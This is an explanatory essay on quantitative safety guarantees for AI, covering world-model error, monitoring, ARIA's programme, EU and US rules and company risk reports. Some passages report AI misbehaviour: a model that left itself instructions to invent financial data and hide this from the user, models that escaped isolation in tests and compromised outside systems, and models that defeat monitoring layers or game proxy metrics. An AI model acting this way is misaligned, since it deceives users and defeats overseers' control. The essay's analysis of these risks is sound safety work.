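Suppose the tank has a main valve and a backup valve, and bursts if both stick open during a filling. The engineers disagree about how often the main valve sticks, so they list models A, B and C. None of them has thought of frost, which on very cold nights can freeze both valves at once.

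| Model | Main valve sticks | Backup also sticks | Probability that the tank bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| B | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Frost (not listed), mild night | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Frost (not listed), very cold night | 1 in 100 | Always | 10⁻² |

The verifier's bound is correct under every listed model, where the probability of a burst on any night is at most 10⁻⁶. If the frost model is true, the probability on a very cold night is 10,000 times higher. With ten such nights a year, the tank has about a 10% chance of bursting each year, whereas the certificate implies at most 0.04%. An assessor who gave the frost model even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right would have to double the bound for very cold nights.

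To avoid such omissions, engineers can make the set broad. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and understandably. The model would list many things a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier would check that the system is safe whichever of them the person does. A self-driving car can allow for any braking physically possible for the car in front. But if it also had to allow for every possible swerve by oncoming drivers, it could never use a two-way road.

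The problem is worse for a system that talks to people. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, posted *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and a commenter asked how anyone could produce such a set for human psychology. If the set includes every way a person might react to a sentence, a verifier can hardly prove any sentence harmless. If it includes only the likely reactions, the guarantee depends on none of them being missed.

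### Learning which models are plausible

A system could also learn from data which models to take seriously. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the majority can overrule the one who is right. Following the most pessimistic member avoids this, but that member's theory may fit the data very badly. Their method therefore follows the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data.

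The plausibility of a theory is its posterior probability, which Bayes' theorem makes proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

Unlucky data can lower the posterior probability of the true theory, but Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times the theory's prior. They compare the inverse of the posterior to a share price that is not expected to rise. If such a price had more than a 1 in 100 chance of growing a hundredfold, an investor could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting, which contradicts the assumption.

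The method ranks all theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at all times:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any theory kept

Suppose the tank's engineers do think of frost. They give the frost theory a prior of 0.001 and divide the rest equally between A, B and C. In their records of 100,000 fillings of similar tanks, all on mild nights, the main valve stuck ten times. A predicts 10 such failures, B predicts 50 and C predicts 100, so B and C become extremely unlikely. The frost theory makes the same predictions as A for mild nights, so the data cannot distinguish between them, and frost ends up with a posterior of about 0.3%.

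For a 99% guarantee that would hold if the frost theory were true, α must be below 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵. The frost theory easily meets this threshold, so on very cold nights the method reports a probability of harm of 10⁻² and blocks the filling. On mild nights, it reports 10⁻⁷ and allows the filling. If the engineers had set α at 0.01, the method would have discarded the frost theory and reported 10⁻⁷ on very cold nights too.

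To choose α correctly, the engineers must know how much prior probability they gave to the true theory, but they don't know which theory is true. If the true theory is not on their list of theories, its prior is zero and no value of α is small enough. Bengio and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the true theory being included. A longer list makes this more likely, but leaves less prior probability for each theory. With a million equally likely theories, a 99% guarantee needs an α below 10⁻⁸, and the method has to keep many more of the pessimistic theories.

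They also prove a result for independent samples from an unchanging source. If all the theories make different predictions, the posterior eventually concentrates on the true one. After enough observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm gives a valid upper bound. The result gives no figure for how many observations are enough. Records from mild nights do not meet its conditions, because A and the frost theory give them the same probabilities. About 300 very cold fillings without a burst would make the frost theory 20 times less likely relative to A, but if the frost theory were true, those fillings would burst about three tanks.

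If the true theory is not on the list, the posterior concentrates on the listed theories that predict the observations best on average. Those theories can still be badly wrong about a rare disaster, because it contributes little to the average.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated game with ten possible actions. Each action gave a random reward, and a reward above a set threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent had to learn which of 1,024 hidden rules determined the rewards. A safety filter blocked any action whose estimated chance of an explosion was too high.

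Over 10,000 games, a low α made the filter reject almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. A high α let through many dangerous actions. For actions with a true explosion probability of 0.5, the filter's estimate was usually too low. At intermediate values of α, the method performed about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. The true rule was always one of the 1,024 candidates, so the experiment measured how much caution reduced the agent's earnings but could not show what happens when the true rule is not among the candidates.

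In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the posteriors, because calculating them exactly is too slow. This estimation adds another source of error, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to prevent the AI agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate.

### Watching for departures from the model

Dalrymple and colleagues also want developers to monitor a system in use and disable it if observations suggest that the world model is inaccurate. Since nobody can safely switch off a self-driving car's controller in traffic, a simpler backup system would take over and stop the car.

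Let b be the bound under the model and q the probability that the model is wrong. Let u be the chance that the monitor gives no warning in time if the model is wrong, and f the chance that the backup fails after a warning. If harm is certain whenever the monitor or the backup fails, and false alarms do no harm, then:

P(harm) ≤ b + q × [u + (1 − u) × f]

If q is 10⁻³, u is 0.1 and f is 0.01, doubt about the model adds about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to the risk, roughly a ninth of what it would add without a monitor. The benefit depends mostly on u, which is hard to estimate for an error that nobody has thought of.

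Monitoring works only if an error produces a visible sign before it causes harm. If ice builds up over several evenings, the valves may take longer to close, and the monitor can raise an alarm. If both valves freeze on the same night, the burst may be the first observation that contradicts the model. The backup must also not depend on the mistaken assumption, but the tank's second valve does.

A sensitive monitor also gives false alarms. If it checks ten times a second and flags any reading with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance under the model, it could raise a false alarm every couple of minutes. To limit false alarms to about one a day, it would have to flag only readings with less than roughly a one in a million chance, and it might then miss a gradual change.

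Another commenter on Ammann's post called monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This would be right if the guarantee were unconditional. But if it depends on a world model, engineers have a good reason to monitor, because they can check some of the guarantee's conditions while the system runs. This dependence also means that the word "guaranteed" overstates what the mathematics can establish.

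### Whether the specification means harm

Sensors can show that a model predicted the wrong pressure, but they can't directly show that engineers defined harm correctly. Suppose the tank heats a hospital, and the engineers define harm only as the tank bursting. Under that definition, an AI system that refuses to fill the tank on a freezing night does no harm, even if the patients suffer from the cold.

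Dalrymple and colleagues offer a broader definition as a starting point, in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a cold ward has a value of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a warm one has 0.9. Refusing to fill the tank, which leaves the ward cold, is harmful if the default is 0.5 but not if it is 0.3. Pressure and temperature readings can't show which default is right.

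Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with records of harm. Suppose that under one theory H means that harm occurred, and under another it means that someone recorded harm. While the records are accurate, the two theories make identical predictions, so the odds between them stay the same even after a million observations. If a harmful event goes unrecorded, the data favour the theory about records. Evidence can therefore lower the odds of the intended definition but never raise them.

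They suggest making α small enough to keep both theories, so that the system uses the more pessimistic one. If the intended definition counts tampering with the records as harm, the system could then avoid even the first act of tampering. This again works only if someone has put the right definition on the list.

A system may be unable to learn the definition from human choices. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that most sources of data cannot determine a person's preferences uniquely, even in unlimited quantities. A substitute that is easier to measure can also fail once a system is designed to satisfy it. For example, an AI system judged by the number of pressure alarms could reduce them by keeping the tank nearly empty.

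They suggest using AI to find situations in which two proposed definitions give different answers, so that people can choose between them. This would reveal disagreements like the one about the hospital, but not a mistake that all the proposed definitions share.

### Objections to guarantees about the physical world

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has produced a comparable guarantee for a machine in the physical world. Engineers verified that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs, but they did not prove that the craft would land. Dickson reports that about half of Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would raise the success rate only from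 about 50% to 60%.

He also argues that to predict whether a new virus is harmful, a verifier would need to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a good enough model, he says, someone would have to measure the body's starting state. A buyer would also have to check that their machine is the one described in the proof, with no hidden defects or altered parts.

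A commenter on the post objected that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences rather than a simulation of the body. This goal is much more realistic, but such a machine could still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. Dickson's criticism does apply to a more ambitious system that Dalrymple and colleagues also describe, which would model how molecular structure causes disease and limit the risk from any sequence.

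Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the British programme described below, replied that the approach does not guarantee a zero failure rate, because specifications can contain probabilities. He corrects Dickson's description but does not say how anyone would establish the probability that the model is right.

Steve Omohundro, another of the proposal's authors, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify existing ones. He also argued that physicists have a complete formal account of everything in ordinary experience. One critic responded that the approximations linking fundamental physics to everyday materials are specific to each application and often rely on experiments, so someone who knew only the fundamental theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Knowing the laws of physics therefore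 does not give a verifier a usable model of frost in a valve.

Omohundro wants to protect infrastructure, for example by proving that hardware does not leak cryptographic keys, which is a narrower aim than guaranteeing against all harm. Another commenter accepted that engineers could prove such properties of a program, but doubted that they could prove it harmless to everything else. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database on the other side of the world, and the verifier could not rule this out without knowing about the bug.

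Dalrymple and colleagues reply to sceptics more generally that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them where others can challenge them. This is an advantage over tests whose assumptions nobody has written down. They add that if no sufficiently accurate world model is possible, then presumably no method can ensure safety. That goes too far if "ensure" means making a system acceptably safe, because airliners are acceptably safe even though nobody has a model of everything that could go wrong with them.

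They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But a model good enough for one dangerous plan to work could still be inadequate for a verifier, which needs a model that is accurate for every action it approves.

Critics and supporters agree most about verifying software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biological models some proposals require are far beyond current science. He supports using AI to produce verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Dickson also favours verifying the code of AI systems, to prevent failures caused by bugs.

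### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). At first, ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI systems. ARIA hoped to provide quantitative guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation, although aviation authorities do not assign failure rates to software.

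Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the plan changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million intended for training specialised AI models into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, and made cybersecurity the main application, according to the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann is now the director and Dalrymple is a technical adviser.

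ARIA did not give error in world models as a reason for these changes. The changes still postpone the hardest tests of whether a guarantee can hold despite such error, because engineers can describe a program's behaviour far more completely than a hospital's or a power grid's. A guarantee about software also depends on a model of the software's surroundings, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. But Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components withstood prolonged attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

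The revised programme still aims to represent doubt about models. Ammann wants a common mathematical language that can express ordinary probabilities, imprecise probabilities (such as the ranges used for self-driving cars) and Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can assign a probability. The language would also express specifications, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. ARIA has recruited specialists in imprecise probability, among other fields, to define it. Engineers could use the language to write down the set of models A, B and C and calculate the worst case, but they would still have to think of including frost in a model.

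Ammann expects AI to do more of the proof search, while people concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore funding tools that show people hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that compare observations with the model. She suggests that for some scientific models, where evidence is mixed and causes are uncertain, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

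By late 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. The earlier projects on physical applications were continuing to their planned end. The team on one of these earlier projects had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses. It was working with companies to build and test systems based on them. Measuring the error in such a model would also require comparing its predictions with real deliveries. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

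## Numbers in AI safety rules and company risk reports

While ARIA's researchers look for ways to prove quantitative guarantees, governments already regulate the most capable AI models, and the companies that build them publish risk assessments. European rules require developers to estimate the probability of harm but let them do so in words instead of numbers. Recent American rules focus on reports, controls and audits.

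### Probability in the European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code, which the European Commission and the EU's AI Board consider adequate. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter expected the chapter to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

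Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer must "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. The estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and the code includes three examples:

| Format | Example in the code |
|---|---|
| Score in words | "moderate" or "critical" |
| Matrix in words | "probability: unlikely" × "impact: high" |
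| Matrix in numbers | "X-Y%" × "X-Y EUR damage" |

A developer can therefore meet the requirement without giving any number. The chapter gives no range for "unlikely", so one company could use the word for a 30% chance and another for a chance of 1 in 10,000. A single score is even less informative, because it combines probability with severity. A 10% chance of €1 million in damage and a one-in-a-million chance of €100 billion both have an expected cost of €100,000. An assessor might call either of them "moderate", although a government would prepare for them very differently.

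The code also leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. For the main systemic risks, they must define tiers by what a model can do, and they may add estimates of risk. A model might reach one tier, for example, if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Evaluators can test for this fairly directly, but the result does not show how likely harm is, because that also depends on who uses the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves.

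Developers must add a safety margin to allow for errors in their assessments and for people getting around safeguards, but the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. An engineer could set the gas tank's valve to shut at 7 bar instead of 8, and the difference would be clear, but it is much harder to tell how far a "moderate" risk lies below an unacceptable one.

Before releasing a model, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would fail. This is useful because a proof about an AI system also depends on conditions that its certificate may omit. Proofs are optional. "High-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" are one of eight examples of safety measures, along with filtering a model's training data.

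### Audits without a risk limit

In 2026 Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to pass a general safety law for the most advanced AI models. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it every year. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that from 2028 an independent auditor will check each year whether a developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. None of the duties these sources describe requires a developer to give a probability.

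The Illinois law closely follows the definitions in the other two states' laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's legislators used numbers for severity but only the word "material" for probability. The definition would not resolve a disagreement about whether the risk is material between a developer who puts the chance of such an incident at 1 in 1,000 a year and one who puts it at 1 in 100,000.

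If a developer has promised to run ten tests and publish a summary, an auditor can confirm that it ran all ten and that the summary matches the results. But the developer could pass this compliance audit even if the tests were poor evidence about the risk. Aviation authorities also check how developers work instead of measuring a failure rate, but they can compare the results with decades of service by similar aircraft, a record that developers of new AI models don't have.

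The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a similar gap. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document. It commits the companies to monitor their models, assign an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes all four commitments, and none contains a probability or a limit on risk. The companies promise "confidence that the technology is operating as intended" without specifying a level of confidence.

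The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding and sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test. It also warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon become obsolete. That warning is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against a limit on the probability of harm. The FAA has kept its figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for decades, although aircraft have changed greatly, and it does not prescribe how engineers should achieve that figure.

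### What company statements reveal

Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "very low" in a system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) of July 2026, and as "low" in one of September. The change implies a less favourable assessment, and it deserves some weight because a company has little to gain from publishing a worse rating. But the words don't show how large the change was. If "very low" meant 1 in 100,000 and "low" meant 1 in 1,000, the risk grew a hundredfold. If they meant 1% and 2%, it doubled from a much higher starting point. The words also don't show whether the models became more dangerous or the evidence about them became weaker.

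In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration. It expects difficulty in making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. An OpenAI document called a safety case may therefore not meet the standards of those industries.

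By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the test at each stage as whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. Outsiders cannot tell how much risk may remain when protections count as sufficient. But the company paused some training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that its standard, whatever it is, can lead to costly refusals.

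OpenAI organises its protections in four layers so that others can prevent harm if one fails. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail together, as it did for the two-channel systems that Littlewood and Rushby studied. If each layer missed 1 dangerous action in 10 and the layers failed independently, only 1 in 10,000 would get past all four. But if 1 dangerous action in 100 came from a model that had learned to defeat every layer, slightly more than 1 in 100 would get through. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on two of the layers, monitoring and sandboxes (restricted environments meant to contain the model). Two layers that each missed 1 dangerous action in 10 would together let through 1 in 100, even if they failed independently.

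On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of AI misbehaviour during training or evaluation. In one, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* repeats the company's warning that the reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. The rate would be 1 in 100 if the six incidents came from 600 runs, but 1 in 100,000 if they came from 600,000. If OpenAI published the number of runs, readers could calculate a minimum rate, which would leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

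Tests before release can also miss whole types of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. The company's existing evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, and then restored limited access. A low probability of harm based only on the original evaluations would have left out the failures that caused the pause.

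### The case for a numerical limit

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare two ways to decide when a model is too dangerous. A capability threshold describes what a model must not be able to do without further safeguards, while a risk threshold sets how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, because they concern the harm directly, but harder to evaluate reliably.

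A risk threshold could make an argument easier to contest. In a hypothetical example, a regulator allows a new model to raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by at most 1 percentage point. The developer assumes that 20 criminal groups will each attempt such an attack once a year, and that the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.15%.

| Groups that attempt an attack | Yearly chance without the model | Yearly chance with the model | Increase |
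|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 point |
| 100 | 9.5% | 13.9% | 4.4 points |

The developer's figures put the model right at the limit. A critic who thinks there are 100 such groups can recalculate and show that the model would exceed the limit. The two can then argue about the number of groups, on which police or security companies may have evidence. If the developer had written only that the added risk was "moderate", the critic would not have known which assumption to challenge.

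The same calculation can be used to set a capability threshold. With 20 groups, the regulator can accept a model that raises their chance of success by half, but not one that doubles it. Evaluators can then design tests to find out how much a model helps. Koessler and colleagues support numerical limits, but for now they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions such as whether to release a model. They think risk thresholds could play a more direct role if estimates become more reliable, and that regulators are the most legitimate people to set them.

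SaferAI, a French non-profit, tried to produce such estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Its researchers built models of nine different cyberattacks, divided each attack into steps, and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models acting as experts estimated how an AI model's scores on two cybersecurity tests would affect these factors. The researchers then combined the estimates by repeatedly drawing random values from the experts' ranges, which gives a range of results instead of a single figure.

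This work makes each assumption visible and can help a company decide which step of an attack to make harder. Its weakest point is the link between test scores and what criminals do in practice, which still rests on judgement. Simulated experts, such as Barrett and colleagues' panel of language models, may share the same mistakes. SaferAI cites nuclear power as an industry that moved from describing risk in words to estimating it in numbers, but nuclear analysts had failure records for valves and pumps. Even with those records, the 1975 estimate of the risk of core melting was probably too low for the world's reactors as a whole.

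### Probabilities that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, oppose using estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three possible foundations for such an estimate. The first is the frequency of past cases, but there are none. The second is a calculation from accepted theory, but nobody has a theory of advanced AI comparable to the physics used to predict an asteroid's path. The third is personal judgement, and they argue that nobody has shown that forecasters are good at judging events of this kind.

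In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on other questions, gave a median of 0.38%. The groups had months to exchange arguments, but the experts' median was still about eight times higher.

A good record on ordinary questions does little to show which group is right. A forecaster can demonstrate skill on questions about elections or prices, where many outcomes have probabilities between 10% and 90%. It is much harder to tell whether a forecaster who says 0.1% should have said 1%. Even if none of the events happened, it would take about 300 comparable forecasts to rule out 1% at 95% confidence, and nobody can collect that many for extinction.

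Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Incident reporting, for example, is cheap and useful whether the risk is 3% or 0.003%. Their advice is harder to follow when a regulator has to permit or forbid the release of a model. A regulator who forbids it has judged the risk too high for the expected benefit, even without writing down a number. But a number would not settle the decision if reasonable estimates fell both above and below the limit of acceptable risk.

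Their argument also applies less to other figures in a risk report. A developer can count how often a filter lets prohibited requests through, and an outsider can repeat the count. Past attacks provide some evidence about the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack, but they do not show what criminals will do with a new model. Regulators could reasonably require a number for the filter, accept a wide range for the attack, and give little weight to any figure for extinction.

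### When one bound is mistaken for safety

A correct number can still mislead if readers apply it to the wrong question. A developer might prove that a model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a user instructions for making a listed pathogen. If the same model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling a major cyberattack, the overall chance of serious harm is about a thousand times the published bound. A headline calling the model "safe to one in a million" would then be false, even though the proof is correct. Under the guaranteed-safe approach, the bound covers only what the developer's specification counts as harm.

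False assurance can also come from a false premise. Developers test dangerous abilities in environments they believe are cut off from the outside world, and the tests' safety depends on that belief being true. In July 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, an AI company.

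As with the gas valve, a probability of damage that assumes the isolation holds leaves out the risk that it fails, and a rating of "very low" based on the same assumption would too. The July incident is evidence against ignoring the chance that an assumption is false, but does not by itself favour words over numbers. OpenAI has since decided not to rely on sandboxing alone. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has strong models try to break out so that it can find weaknesses first.

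### How people respond to words and numbers

Graydon and Holloway feared that readers would trust a number more than a verbal judgement of equal quality. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested a related concern with national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). In their survey experiments, participants decided whether to support risky actions after reading assessments that gave probabilities in either words or numbers. Contrary to what critics of precise estimates had predicted, those who read numbers were less willing to support the actions and more interested in gathering more information.

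The same researchers found that using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to produce the estimates themselves, especially the participants with the poorest judgement. Both results matter for AI because a company's staff produce the estimates and regulators or executives read them. A regulator might become more careful on seeing "2%", even though the person who wrote it should have said 10%. The experiments used hypothetical decisions, so they provide only indirect evidence about people who have a product to release or a law to enforce.

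Words for probability can also be misunderstood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its verbal terms numerically, so that "very unlikely", for example, means a chance below 10%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), by David Budescu and colleagues, reports how people in 25 samples from 24 countries understood these terms. People generally took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought people's interpretations closer to the official meaning and helped them distinguish the terms more clearly.

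On this evidence, some readers of "very low" may imagine a higher risk than the assessor had in mind, so words alone are not reliably cautious or reassuring. A developer could add a range, as in "low (between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year)". But the IPCC's lowest category covers everything below 1%, so the study does not show whether people can tell a risk of 1 in a million from a risk of 1 in 10,000.

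In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces public trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants noticed when a fact came with a statement of uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall occurred when the researchers described the uncertainty in words. The topics included migration and global warming, not the safety of a company's own product, but the result gives companies that may worry about losing public trust little reason to remove a numerical range from a report.

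### Conditions, limits and past estimates

The simplest improvement is to put the conditions next to the number. The European code already requires developers to describe when their justification would fail, but a reader who sees only the headline figure will miss a condition on another page. A test report could give a 1 in 10,000 chance of damage to outside systems if the isolation holds, a 1 in 200 chance that the isolation fails, and a 10% chance of damage if it does. The overall chance of damage is then about 6 in 10,000. A critic who thinks the isolation fails 1 time in 20 can recalculate it as about 50 in 10,000.

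Regulators could also limit how low a failure rate developers may claim, as they do for nuclear software. A developer who claimed a 1 in 100 failure rate for each of four layers could multiply them and claim 1 in 100 million overall. A limit of, say, 1 in 1,000 for any set of protections that might share a weakness would prevent this. The exact limit would be a convention, as it is for British reactors, but it would give developers a reason to add a different kind of safeguard instead of refining their calculation. Given the July 2026 incident, a regulator could defend a stricter limit for claims about isolation than for claims about a filter that outsiders have tested thousands of times.

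Outside experts need enough access to challenge the evidence as well as the arithmetic. Under the European code, developers must give independent evaluators access to the most capable released version of a model and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Developers must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Developers also send the AI Office at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more, which is important because five examples have only a 41% chance of including a case of misbehavior if the model misbehaves in one run out of ten.

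American auditors could take on some of this work. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes rules on auditors' independence from the companies they examine. Independence helps, but an independent auditor may still be told only to check that controls are operating. Asking the auditor to look for ways the isolation or monitoring could fail would produce better evidence about the premises of a risk estimate.

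Regulators can also score past estimates. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a developer gives a 5% chance of an isolation failure in each of 20 tests, and three fail, its score is:

[17 × (0.05 − 0)² + 3 × (0.05 − 1)²] / 20 = 0.1375

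A forecast of 15% for every test would have scored 0.1275. If the true rate had been 5%, the chance of three or more failures would have been only about 8%, so the regulator would have good reason to question the developer's next estimate, even though the difference in scores looks small. Nobody can score a forecast of "unlikely" this way until its author gives a number.

Existing rules would provide some material for such a record. Illinois will require large developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments and results, which would make it easier to compare claims from year to year. OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover both Californian and European requirements, so outsiders could track one set of methods under both laws. The European code also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest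 risk tier they have reached so far. They may give this estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and regulators can check it without waiting for a disaster.

A developer that predicts capabilities well may still predict catastrophes badly, because catastrophes depend on people and defences as well as models. But the safety margin in the European code must take account of how accurate similar assessments have been. If a developer expected to reach a tier in 2029 and reached it in 2027, the AI Office could reasonably ask for a wider margin on the next model.
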